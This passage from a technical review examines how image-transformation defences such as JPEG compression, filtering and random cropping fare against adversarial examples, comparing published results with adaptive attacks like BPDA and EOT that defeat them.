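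Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values. Guo and colleagues reduced each colour value to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels about 36 brightness steps apart. A perturbation of 8 steps has no effect on most pixels after rounding, but it moves roughly one in five to the next level, a change of 36 steps. The method suits handwritten digits better than photographs because most pixels in a digit are nearly black or nearly white, far from a rounding boundary.

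In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used bit-depth reduction and smoothing to detect attacks. Their detector flags an image if the network's outputs before and after the transformation differ too much. Against eleven attacks designed without knowledge of the detector, it caught 98% of attacked digits and 85% of attacked CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, while wrongly flagging around 5% of clean images.

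Blur, a low-pass filter, weakens fine detail in both the image and the perturbation. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it. If three neighbouring pixels have the values 100, 100 and 130, their average is 110 but their median is 100, so the isolated change disappears. A median filter also preserves many sharp edges that averaging would blur.

Cropping and rescaling an image shifts the perturbation and changes its scale. Guo and colleagues took 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from each 224-by-224 image, enlarged them to full size, and averaged the network's predictions. Each crop contains only 16% of the image's area. Enlarging it to 2.5 times its width and height divides every frequency by 2.5, so a pattern at 0.5 cycles per pixel drops to 0.2, and different filters in the network respond to it.

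Total variation minimization rebuilds the image from some of its pixels. Guo and colleagues dropped each pixel with a probability of 0.5, then looked for the image $z$ that minimizes

$$\|X \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda_{\text{TV}}\,\text{TV}_2(z)$$

Here $x$ is the image that the defender receives, and the mask $X$ is 1 for the pixels that remain and 0 for the others. The first term keeps $z$ close to the remaining pixels. The second, with a weight of 0.03, penalizes differences between neighbouring rows and columns:

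$$\text{TV}_2(z) = \sum_k \Big[\sum_{i \ge 2} \|z(i,:,k) - z(i-1,:,k)\|_2 + \sum_{j \ge 2} \|z(:,j,k) - z(:,j-1,k)\|_2\Big]$$

where $k$ runs over the colour channels. In a single row of 224 pixels, one edge where brightness rises from 50 to 150 adds 100 to the total variation. A perturbation that alternates between +4 and −4 adds 8 at each of 223 steps, or 1,784. The minimization therefore tends to keep the edge and smooth out the perturbation, along with any real fine texture.

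Image quilting rebuilds the received image entirely from patches of clean photographs. Guo and colleagues collected a million 5-by-5 patches from ImageNet photographs. For each place in the attacked image, the algorithm picks the patch with the most similar pixels, or one of the ten most similar at random, and cuts the patches so that they join smoothly. The attacker can still affect the result by changing which patches the algorithm picks. Where a perturbation doesn't change the choice of patch, quilting removes it completely.

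### The early JPEG trials

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) ran one of the first trials in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*. Because image datasets consist of JPEG files, they reasoned that a perturbation would probably move an image outside the set of images that JPEG can produce, and that compressing the image again might move it back. They attacked OverFeat, an early convolutional network, with FGSM on the ImageNet validation set and compressed the resulting images at quality 75.

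OverFeat labelled 58% of the clean images correctly. Adversarial perturbations of up to 1/255 reduced this to 23%, and JPEG compression raised it back up to 48%. At 5/255, JPEG raised accuracy from 11% to 26%, and at 10/255 it raised accuracy from 9% to 17%. Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that JPEG reverses many small perturbations but does not protect against larger ones.

*Shield* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) compared JPEG compression to a median filter and to total variation denoising (without dropping pixels) on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The target was a ResNet-50, and the attackers were unaware of the defence. The table gives accuracy in percent for some settings. FGSM and its iterative version had a budget of 4/255.

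| Transformation | No attack | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool | Iterative FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| JPEG, quality 40 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 60.1 | 51.1 |
| Median filter, 5 by 5 | 58.5 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 53.6 | 49.7 |
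| Total variation denoising, weight 20 | 71.9 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 61.9 | 50.3 |

Das and colleagues attribute the recovery of accuracy against DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack to JPEG's rounding, which destroys the high frequencies of the perturbations. The results at quality 100 make this doubtful. Nearly all the accuracy came back at that setting, even though JPEG rounds coefficients only to the nearest whole number and so removes very little. The lower colour resolution may have helped. These perturbations were also more than 20 times smaller than those of the FGSM attacks and had only just changed the output, so almost any alteration to the image may have been enough to restore the original output.

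The two FGSM columns are better evidence that compression removes some of the perturbation. Iterative FGSM lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points at quality 100 but by only 5 at quality 20, in each case relative to clean images compressed the same way. The type of transformation seems to matter little, though. JPEG at quality 40, the smaller median filter and total variation denoising all remove fine detail. All three leave clean accuracy at 71% to 72%, and their accuracies under each attack are within about two points of one another.

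The complete Shield defence compresses each 8-by-8 block at a randomly chosen quality and combines four networks retrained on compressed images. Its accuracy was 72.1% on clean images, 65.6% against iterative FGSM and 59.3% against FGSM. The attacker computed the perturbations on the original network, not the retrained ones, so part of the gain probably comes from the change of network.

Liu and colleagues disagree with Das and colleagues about why JPEG works. They measured FGSM perturbations in the DCT blocks, found them spread almost randomly over all 64 frequencies, and concluded that standard JPEG is badly suited to removing them because it rounds the low frequencies finely. But *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the benefit of both formats mainly to suppressing high frequencies. The two findings are compatible, because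 a perturbation can be present in every band while rounding removes it most reliably in the high bands, where the image's own coefficients are near zero.

Liu and colleagues designed their own table, with a step of 20 for the 15 frequencies that vary most in clean images and 30 for the other 49. They tested it on 100 images that the network MobileNet had labelled correctly, using six attacks. Average accuracy under attack was 3.5% with no defence, 21% with JPEG at quality 90 and 56% with the new table. The two-pass version reached 91%, but in that trial the defender had already rounded the images before the attack, which a defender cannot do when the attacker supplies the picture.

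The two groups also got very different results for DeepFool. JPEG at quality 90 restored accuracy to 74% for Das and colleagues but left it at 9% for Liu and colleagues. The gap might be due to their different networks and software, or to DeepFool's setting for how far to continue after the output changes. A claim that JPEG stops DeepFool is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the perturbation.

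### The trials of Guo and colleagues

Guo and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by making the perturbations of all four attacks similar in size. They measured size as the ℓ2 length of the perturbation divided by that of the image, and increased it to about 0.08. They report that a ratio of 0.075 corresponds to a per-pixel change of 0.03, or nearly 8/255, for iterative FGSM. They also enlarged the perturbations from DeepFool and from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Das and colleagues chose not to enlarge perturbations because they thought it defeated the purpose of attacks that look for a minimal change. Without enlargement, however, a trial mainly tests how easily a network recovers from an attack that barely succeeded.

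In the first experiment, unaware attackers targeted a standard ResNet-50 that received transformed ImageNet images. Without a defence, the attacks nearly always succeeded, except for FGSM, which succeeded 80% to 90% of the time. The network classified 40% to 60% of the attacked images correctly with averaging over 30 crops, and 30% to 40% with total variation minimization or quilting. The most a defence could achieve was 76%, the network's accuracy on clean images. Stronger attacks affected quilting the least, but quilting severely lowered accuracy on clean images.

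Cropping may have done best partly because ResNet-50 had trained on cropped and rescaled photographs. It had never trained on quilted images, so it could misclassify them even when quilting had removed the perturbation. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a new ResNet-50 for each of the other transformations and tested it on the attacked images from the first experiment. Every transformation worked much better with retraining, and quilting withstood 80% to 90% of the attacks even when the perturbations were largest.

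But this second experiment changed both the networks, which could now interpret transformed images, and the attacks, which were now computed on a different network. Two more sets of results help separate these effects. The table gives the percent accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on quilted images, at a perturbation size of 0.06. In both columns, the attacker does not know about the quilting.

| Attack | Perturbation computed on the standard network | Perturbation computed on the retrained network |
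|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 69.7 |
| FGSM | 65.5 | 39.6 |
| Iterative FGSM | 65.6 | 33.2 |
| DeepFool | 65.2 | 34.5 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 64.1 | 30.5 |

When the attacker had the right network, accuracy under attack fell to between 31% and 40%, about the same range as before retraining. Retraining did fix clean accuracy, which rose to 70%, but most of the apparent gain in robustness came from giving the attacker the wrong network.

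Bit-depth reduction and JPEG were weak defences when the attacker had the retrained network, probably because a network trained on JPEG images relies on the patterns JPEG preserves, so perturbations computed on it use those patterns too. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect in networks trained on low-pass-filtered images, where PGD perturbations concentrated their energy at the frequencies the filter kept.

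Guo and colleagues also compared their defences with a network trained on FGSM examples from several models. That network reached 69% accuracy against FGSM but only 5% against iterative FGSM and 2% against DeepFool, far below the accuracy with the transformations. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the transformations, because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but did not know about the transformations applied to the other networks' inputs. Athalye and colleagues later reproduced the main results, then bypassed each transformation with adaptive attacks.

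### Removal, misalignment or any disturbance

The success of these transformations does not show that the attacks depended on the structure of the perturbations. A perturbation might also stop working because its pattern no longer lines up with the network's filters, or because any change at all would break it.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, tested misalignment almost in isolation. They enlarged images to 330 by 330 pixels and placed them in a 331 by 331 frame, which allows four positions. The attacker optimized the perturbation for three positions, and the network then received the image in the fourth. In a separate test, the attacker optimized for the 330-pixel image and the defender enlarged it by one pixel. The table shows the accuracy of Inception-v3, in percent, on images that it labels correctly without an attack.

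| Attack | Positions the attacker used | Fourth position | Size the attacker used | One pixel larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 36.4 | 39.6 | 30.8 | 56.2 |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 34.5 | 38.8 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepFool | 0.9 | 97.2 | 2.6 | 99.4 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.8 | 70.2 | 2.6 | 97.8 |

Shifting an image by one pixel changes the phases of its frequency components but not their amplitudes, except for small effects at the border. The perturbation therefore kept its spectrum and texture, yet DeepFool still failed on nearly every image. So a transformation can stop this attack without disrupting either property. The shift barely weakened FGSM, so misalignment alone cannot explain why blur or JPEG reduces FGSM's success.

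Minimal attacks may fail even when their alignment is undisturbed. Xie and colleagues also changed the brightness of whole images at random, by up to 32/255. This moves no pixels and adds the same amount to each, except those that reach pure black or white. It raised Inception-v3's accuracy against DeepFool from 0% to 79%, but against FGSM at 2/255 only from 33% to 35%. Similarly, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) attributes the success of a small median filter against Carlini and Wagner's attacks partly to the fact that they are designed to change the input as little as possible. Recovery from minimal attacks is therefore poor evidence for any theory about frequencies.

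In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured the destruction rate of several image transformations, meaning the share of successful attacks that no longer fool the network after the transformation. On 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed under 5% of FGSM and iterative FGSM attacks. Blur, JPEG compression and random Gaussian noise destroyed more, up to 80% or 90% for iterative methods.

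Random noise does not remove any frequency band, so its success suggests that some iterative perturbations are simply fragile. Kurakin and colleagues also printed attacked images and photographed them with a phone, which combines slight misalignment with blur, noise and changes in lighting. At a perturbation size of 16/255, this destroyed 12.5% of FGSM attacks, 40% of iterative FGSM attacks and 72% of attacks that targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability. The researchers suggest that iterative methods exploit subtler patterns, which are easier to destroy.

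They did not match the size of the noise to that of the changes made by blur or JPEG, so the comparison cannot show whether either works better than noise. Dziugaite and colleagues did match it, by recording how much JPEG had changed each pixel value of an attacked image, shuffling these changes at random, and adding them to the attacked image. The shuffled changes have the same size and distribution of values as the real ones, but no longer depend on the image's content. At a budget of 1/255, accuracy was 23% without a transformation, 48% with real JPEG and 7% with the shuffled changes.

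This is the most direct evidence in these trials that JPEG does more than disturb the image. However, Dziugaite and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean images with the same shuffled changes, so the noise alone may have made OverFeat fail, regardless of its effect on the perturbation. JPEG also makes most of its changes around edges and detail, and shuffling moves many of them to smooth areas, where they could do more harm. The test covers only FGSM at its smallest budget, not the iterative attacks that Kurakin and colleagues found most fragile.

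*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that perturbations optimized to survive Gaussian noise also survived rotation, blur and JPEG better, although the attack had not used those transformations. This fits the idea that many transformations exploit the same general fragility in perturbations. But averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image may also make the perturbation smoother, which would leave less for blur and JPEG to remove.

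Noise can also be used to test the defended network directly. A defence that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in general should also reduce its mistakes on noisy images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) tested several published defences that had worked by giving the attacker uninformative gradients, and found no improvement on images with Gaussian noise. It suggests this check for future defences because it requires no attack, so a weak attack cannot distort the result.

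### A wavelet defence against patches and clothing

All these transformations rely on the perturbation being small. Some attacks instead replace part of the scene with a conspicuous pattern, such as a printed patch held by a person or a texture covering their clothes, so that an object detector misses the person. These patterns contain large blocks of colour. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* that defences which filter only high frequencies are unlikely to remove them.

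Their own results support this. In videos of people wearing one such texture, a detector scored 0.23 out of 100 undefended and 0.19 with the JPEG defence of Liu and colleagues. The score is average precision, which combines the share of people the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by its box and the true box is at least half of their combined area.

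The new defence uses frequencies to locate the pattern instead of filtering the whole image. It converts the image to greyscale and splits it with Haar wavelets, which compare neighbouring areas. For a 2-by-2 block with values $a, b$ in the top row and $c, d$ in the bottom row, the three detail coefficients are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(c+d-a-b), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c)$$

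They measure horizontal, vertical and diagonal differences. The value $\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b+c+d)$ becomes one pixel of a smaller image, and the procedure repeats on that image. The first level compares single pixels, the second 2-by-2 areas and the third 4-by-4 areas.

At each level, the defence combines the three coefficients into one measure of strength, averages it over neighbouring positions and flags places where it exceeds a threshold. It then blurs every area flagged at any level. A distant person is small enough for the whole body to be flagged at coarse levels, so the defence runs the detector on four versions of the image, with zero to three levels of masking, and merges the detections. The method works because patches and textures had much stronger coefficients than ordinary parts of photographs at most levels.

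An attacker could avoid the mask by using a faint pattern, so Zhang, Chang and colleagues combined the mask with a detector adversarially trained against changes of up to 8/255. They tested the combination against three adaptive attacks. One followed gradients through both the mask and the detector, one penalized strong wavelet coefficients, and one limited the pattern's contrast to stay below the threshold. The table shows Faster R-CNN's average precision under adaptive attack.

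| Attack | No defence | Mask alone | Adversarial training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 96.3 | 96.0 | 96.1 |
| Patch on a flat board | 37.0 | 58.8 | 55.5 | 88.0 |
| Patch on a T-shirt | 8.9 | 60.2 | 9.6 | 62.0 |
| Clothing texture | 0.2 | 15.9 | 29.1 | 70.1 |
| Camouflage clothing | 0.3 | 4.7 | 39.6 | 54.6 |

The combination averaged 68.7 over the four attacks, 21.7 points more than the best earlier defence with the same adversarially trained detector. When a Fourier transform or a DCT of the whole image replaced the wavelets, precision against the flat patch was about 55, no better than with adversarial training alone. The mask therefore helps because it can locate the pattern, which a spectrum of the whole image cannot do.

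But the argument for combining the two parts is incomplete. Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that small pixel changes produce small wavelet coefficients. They conclude that an attacker who keeps the coefficients small can make only small pixel changes, but the proof does not establish this converse. A large area of uniform colour has coefficients of zero everywhere except at its edges, however much it differs from the original image. Because the mask uses a greyscale copy, it would also miss a pattern of red and green areas of equal brightness. The attack with the penalty on coefficients could in principle produce such patterns, but the researchers did not test them specifically.

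Against a flat patch, the mask alone scored 83.8 when the attacker was unaware of the defence and 58.8 under the best adaptive attack. Against the clothing texture, it scored 85.9 on recorded videos with an unaware attacker and 15.9 on computer-rendered people with an adaptive one. The different images may explain part of this larger drop, but in the patch test only the attacker's knowledge changed.

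## Tests of the same transformations against adaptive attackers

Guo and colleagues tried to attack their complete system, including the transformation, and failed. They attributed this to the randomness of their best transformations, which the attacker cannot see. But an attack can fail either because no harmful perturbation exists within the budget or because the attack did not find one that does.

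PGD can easily miss adversarial perturbations when JPEG compression comes before the network. JPEG rounds its coefficients, so a tiny change to the image usually has no effect on the output, and the gradient is zero. A larger change can still push a coefficient to the next rounded value, but PGD can't use the gradient to find it.

Random transformations cause a different problem for the attacker. The attacker can compute a gradient for one random crop, but the network will receive another crop, for which the best change to a pixel may be the opposite.

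Athalye and colleagues call such missing, wrong or noisy gradients "obfuscated gradients". The term includes gradients that shrink to nothing or grow without limit over a long computation, which can happen when a generative model cleans the image.

### Restoring the gradient

To get past a step without a useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real transformation $t$ forwards, so the network sees exactly what it would see in use. When computing the gradient, the attacker pretends that $t$ was some smooth function that behaves similarly. The simplest stand-in is the identity, which leaves the image unchanged:

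$$\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y) \;\approx\; \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z = t(x)}$$

The attacker transforms the image, computes the network's gradient at the transformed image, and applies the resulting step to the untransformed one. This makes sense for any defence meant to leave clean images almost unchanged.

The identity is a reasonable stand-in for JPEG in the backward pass. Rounding can leave a perturbation just as strong on average, so a slope of 1 is wrong at almost every point but roughly right on average, and PGD takes enough steps for the average to matter. The forward pass must still use the real transformation. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both passes against two other defences, the attack was many times weaker against one and useless against the other.

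For random transformations, the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over $m$ random draws $t_1, \dots, t_m$:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(f(t_j(x)), y)$$

Suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises the loss for 70% of crops and lowers it by the same amount for the other 30%. An attacker who uses one crop moves the pixel the wrong way 30% of the time, but averaging over 30 crops reduces this to less than 2%. If a transformation is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker combines the two methods.

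### The defences at ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues used these methods on nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, but not proven, to be robust to attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their measured robustness held up.

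The seven included the transformations of Guo and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues attacked cropping with EOT, bit-depth reduction and JPEG with BPDA, and total variation minimization and quilting with both. For bit-depth reduction and JPEG, they used the identity function as the stand-in. The strongest transformations had previously kept accuracy above 60%. These attacks reduced it to 0% and made the network give every image the wrong label that the attacker had chosen.

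The perturbations were tiny. The summary table of results lists an ℓ2 distance of 0.005, normalized for the number of pixels, which is about 1.3 brightness steps out of 255. The text gives the size as 0.01 on the scale that Guo and colleagues used, a sixth of the 0.06 at which their retrained network had withstood most unaware attacks. (The text also mentions a root-mean-square size of 0.05, which does not fit the other two figures and may be a slip.)

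The random resizing and padding defense of Xie and colleagues failed in the same way. They had tested an attack on a small set of fixed positions, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and had dismissed an attack on the full range of positions as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0% at a budget of 8/255, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked on all ten random draws.

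They also list five signs that an evaluation has missed perturbations because of bad gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack has more chances to improve, so it has probably got stuck.
- An attack without access to the model does better than an attack with full access. The attacker with full access could have used the same perturbation.
- Some images survive an attack with no budget. Such an attacker could replace the whole picture, so every attack should succeed.
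- Random search, with 100,000 or more samples within the budget, finds perturbations where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not noticeably raise the attack's success rate.

The published results for one of the nine defences showed the second sign. This defence replaced each brightness value with a row of on-off values and added adversarial training. Its accuracy was 80% against the designers' attack with full access, but only 67% against perturbations transferred from another network. BPDA lowered accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reaches without the encoding.

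### Many random transformations together

An obvious response was to add more randomness. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT, 2019) applies a random selection of blurs, noise, colour shifts, crops, compression and other operations in random order. Its designers reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences. They tested it using BPDA, with small neural networks trained to stand in for the transformations.

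In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) checked whether those stand-ins were good enough. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt BaRT with help from its designers and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All the attacks used 40 steps of PGD with EOT and a budget of 16/255, and differed only in how they obtained gradients. The table gives accuracy in percent.

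| Gradient of the transformations | 26 transformations | The 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Trained stand-ins for most | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact where possible, trained stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2 | – |
| Exact | – | 26.1 |

The trained stand-ins gave the weakest attack, weaker even than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. One reason is that each output pixel of a stand-in could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while a crop of a 224-by-224 image can move content much further. BaRT also applies many transformations in a row, so one inaccurate stand-in can distort the gradient for the whole sequence. The strength of a BPDA attack therefore depends on how accurate its approximation is, and the use of BPDA alone is little evidence that an evaluation was strong.

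Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this kind they could. They used only differentiable transformations, which removed the need to approximate gradients, and searched automatically for the settings that gave the highest robust accuracy. They also built a stronger attack that reduces gradient noise. It averages the network's scores over the random draws before computing the loss, gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections (shortcuts around its layers), and combines several kinds of momentum.

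| Attack | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Imagenette, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| PGD with EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| The new attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, the standard adaptive attack alone gave a robust accuracy of 71% for a defence with almost no robustness. The attack used exact gradients and averaged over random draws, but still missed most of the harmful perturbations. Of the improvements made to the attack, momentum made the largest difference. The other improvements without momentum left accuracy at 51%, while momentum without the new loss reduced it to 23%. AutoAttack did worst, partly because it usually stops at the first wrong answer, which may be due to chance when the defence is random.

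The random defence kept some robustness on CIFAR-10, but less than ordinary adversarial training, which reached 45.3% there and 37.1% on Imagenette. Combining the two raised the random defence's robustness to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 and only 8.7% on Imagenette. Adversarial training needs a strong attack that runs quickly, but the new attack took more than 1,000 steps to level off.

### What the randomness contributes

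Attackers often do not even need EOT. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated earlier adaptive attacks with a single random draw per step. Athalye and colleagues had used 30,000 gradients per image (1,000 steps with 30 draws each) against the defence of Guo and colleagues, and succeeded every time. Gao and colleagues succeeded 99.0% of the time with 1,000 gradients and a smaller step size. Against the defence of Xie and colleagues, they reached 100% with 200 gradients. Because PGD takes many small steps, each with a new draw, errors from individual draws largely cancel during the attack.

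Averaging over several random draws starts to help the attacker when the randomness is large. With heavy Gaussian noise on ImageNet images, an attack using 100 steps with ten draws per step produced the attacker's chosen label 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw per step.

When the randomness is large, the network makes mistakes because the images are heavily altered. Developers usually fix this by training the network on transformed images, but Gao and colleagues argue that this training also removes the protection. If a network gives the same answer with or without the transformation, a perturbation that fools it without the transformation will also fool it when the transformation is applied.

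They prove this for a simple case. Each input is one number $x$, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of $x$, and the attacker can shift $x$ by ε. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ to $x$. Training moves the classifier's threshold to match the new average, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the effect of the randomness. The table applies their formulas with ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.

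| Version | Accuracy without attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, which rises when the defence is added and falls back as the classifier adapts. The apparent gain comes from excluding inputs that the classifier gets wrong because of the defence. The last column, which covers all inputs, is even stronger evidence against the defence. It shows that the random shift lowers accuracy under attack, because the classifier makes many more mistakes even without an attack.

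Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks when they applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette images. Before retraining, the transformations blocked many attacks but lowered accuracy on clean images. Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attacks then succeeded nearly every time.

### Newer transformation defences

Developers still propose defences of this type, and most now report some adaptive tests. "Ensemble everything everywhere", proposed in 2024, gives the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, then combines predictions from several layers with a rule that limits the influence of any single layer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked this defence on 100 test images per dataset with a budget of 8/255.

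| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed with a plain average in place of the combining rule | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing the combining rule, so part of the obstacle to the attack was in the network rather than in the random input. Two existing tests would have exposed the problem in advance. The first, a plot of the loss around an image, showed many spikes, which leave a gradient attack stuck. In the second, the evaluators retrained the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of images, so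 it was too weak to support any claim of robustness.

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) describes a defence meant to make gradient averaging fail. It places four small trainable filters in front of a frozen ImageNet network and trains them so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions. At a budget of 4/255, adaptive attacks reduced accuracy to 0% with JPEG compression on all four networks tested, and to between 0% and 11% with BaRT. DRIFT kept 48% to 57% accuracy under attacks with EOT.

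Almost all of this robustness to adaptive attacks comes from the disagreement between the filters' gradients. When Guesmi and Shafique trained the filters without it, accuracy on the ResNet-v2 network was 75.7% against an attack unaware of the defense but 3.7% against an adaptive one. It is unclear whether the disagreement removes harmful perturbations or only makes them hard to find. Their theorem does not resolve this, because it covers perturbations computed on one filter and transferred to the others, while an adaptive attacker optimizes over all the filters together.

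Some of their results suggest that the attacks could be stronger. An attack that reduces gradient noise but does not account for the defence left ResNet-v2 with 53.4% accuracy, about the same as adaptive PGD (53.8%) and not far above adaptive AutoAttack (50.1%). An attacker who knows the defence ought to do much better than one who does not. Adding BPDA weakened the attack, as expected for filters that already have exact gradients, yet they highlight the resulting higher accuracies. The adaptive attacks also used 40 steps, while Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than 1,000.

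Guesmi and Shafique checked that their gradients were neither vanishing nor wrong, and that the loss surface was smooth near an image. These checks rule out a failure like JPEG's zero gradient, but they do not show that following the gradient leads to the worst perturbation within the budget. Their filters have a skip connection, and *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong gradient masking in fully differentiable models with a broadly similar front end. An independent attack with more steps and less noisy gradients would be a better test.

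Another new paper, *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026), still treats a missing gradient as protection. It defends vision transformers that save computation by ignoring unimportant parts of an image against attacks that leave the label unchanged but try to make the network do more work. Random resizing, a median filter and JPEG together reduced the attack's success from 60.6% to 7.5% on one model, but lowered clean accuracy by 7 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues list JPEG's non-differentiability among its benefits. However, the attack in this test optimizes through the model and not through the three transformations. Athalye and colleagues had already defeated two of them, resizing and JPEG, in 2018.

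### The case for an imperfect defence

The best argument for these defences is that many real attackers will not adapt. In *MissClick* (2026), an attack on models that decide where to click on a screen, JPEG compression or blur cut the attack's success rate from about 75% to below 21%. The paper states that this does not establish robustness to an attack optimized through the preprocessing. Still, an operator who faces only attackers unaware of the preprocessing would gain a lot from it, and it takes almost no compute.

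How long that gain lasts depends on how hard the defence is to guess. An attacker would try JPEG and blur first, and can optimize a perturbation to survive both without knowing which one the operator uses. Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency perturbations got past four preprocessors that were not used in making them, so even this optimization may not be necessary.

A second argument is that the transformation makes attacks require more computation. Athalye and colleagues argue that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. The extra computation is also small for attackers who have the model's weights. A graphics card can compute 1,000 gradients of a ResNet-50 in well under a minute, although slow transformations such as quilting add to this time.

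The expertise needed to design an adaptive attack has been a larger obstacle, but AI agents are reducing it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They collected 51 working implementations of published defences, gave AI agents the paper and code for each, and asked the agents to produce adversarial examples. In the first version of the study, the best agent broke 21% of them. In the version published at ICML later that year, the success rate was 37% with a combination of agents, and 87% on defences rewritten as simple exercises. Models have become much better at software work since then, so 37% probably understates what agents can do now.

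Randomness is more useful against attackers who can only send images and see the model's answers. Gao and colleagues accept that it disrupts a search with few queries, because the same image can get different answers. In a 2022 blog post about their work, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, they report finding no evidence of this benefit against attackers with full access.

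Some evidence suggests that these transformations can still help against an adaptive attacker. *DRIFT* (2026), which shares only its name with the defence of Guesmi and Shafique, describes an adversarial patch that makes robot-control models fail at their tasks. JPEG at quality 50 reduced the attack's success rate to 2%. When the attacker optimized through JPEG, the success rate rose to 28.7%, still well below the rate without JPEG. A partial benefit is plausible because in the linear model a filter also weakens an adaptive attack, though much less than one designed without knowledge of the filter. But the 28.7% figure comes from one adaptive attack at one quality setting, and a better attack could succeed more often.

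Any such benefit also requires the transformation to come after the attacker's change. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite order, in which a platform compresses an image before the attacker perturbs it. On CIFAR-100, a single-step attack left a ResNet-18 with 23.4% accuracy on ordinary images and 8.5% on images already compressed with JPEG. They attribute the difference to smaller margins, because compression removes information that the network uses.

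The size of the effect is uncertain. Evans and colleagues say that the budgets were identical, but they list larger default budgets for the attacks on compressed images and, for PGD, twice as many steps. Their proof does not resolve this uncertainty. It limits how fast the network's scores can change, which implies a minimum size for a successful perturbation, but they state the result as a maximum.

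### What an adaptive test can prove

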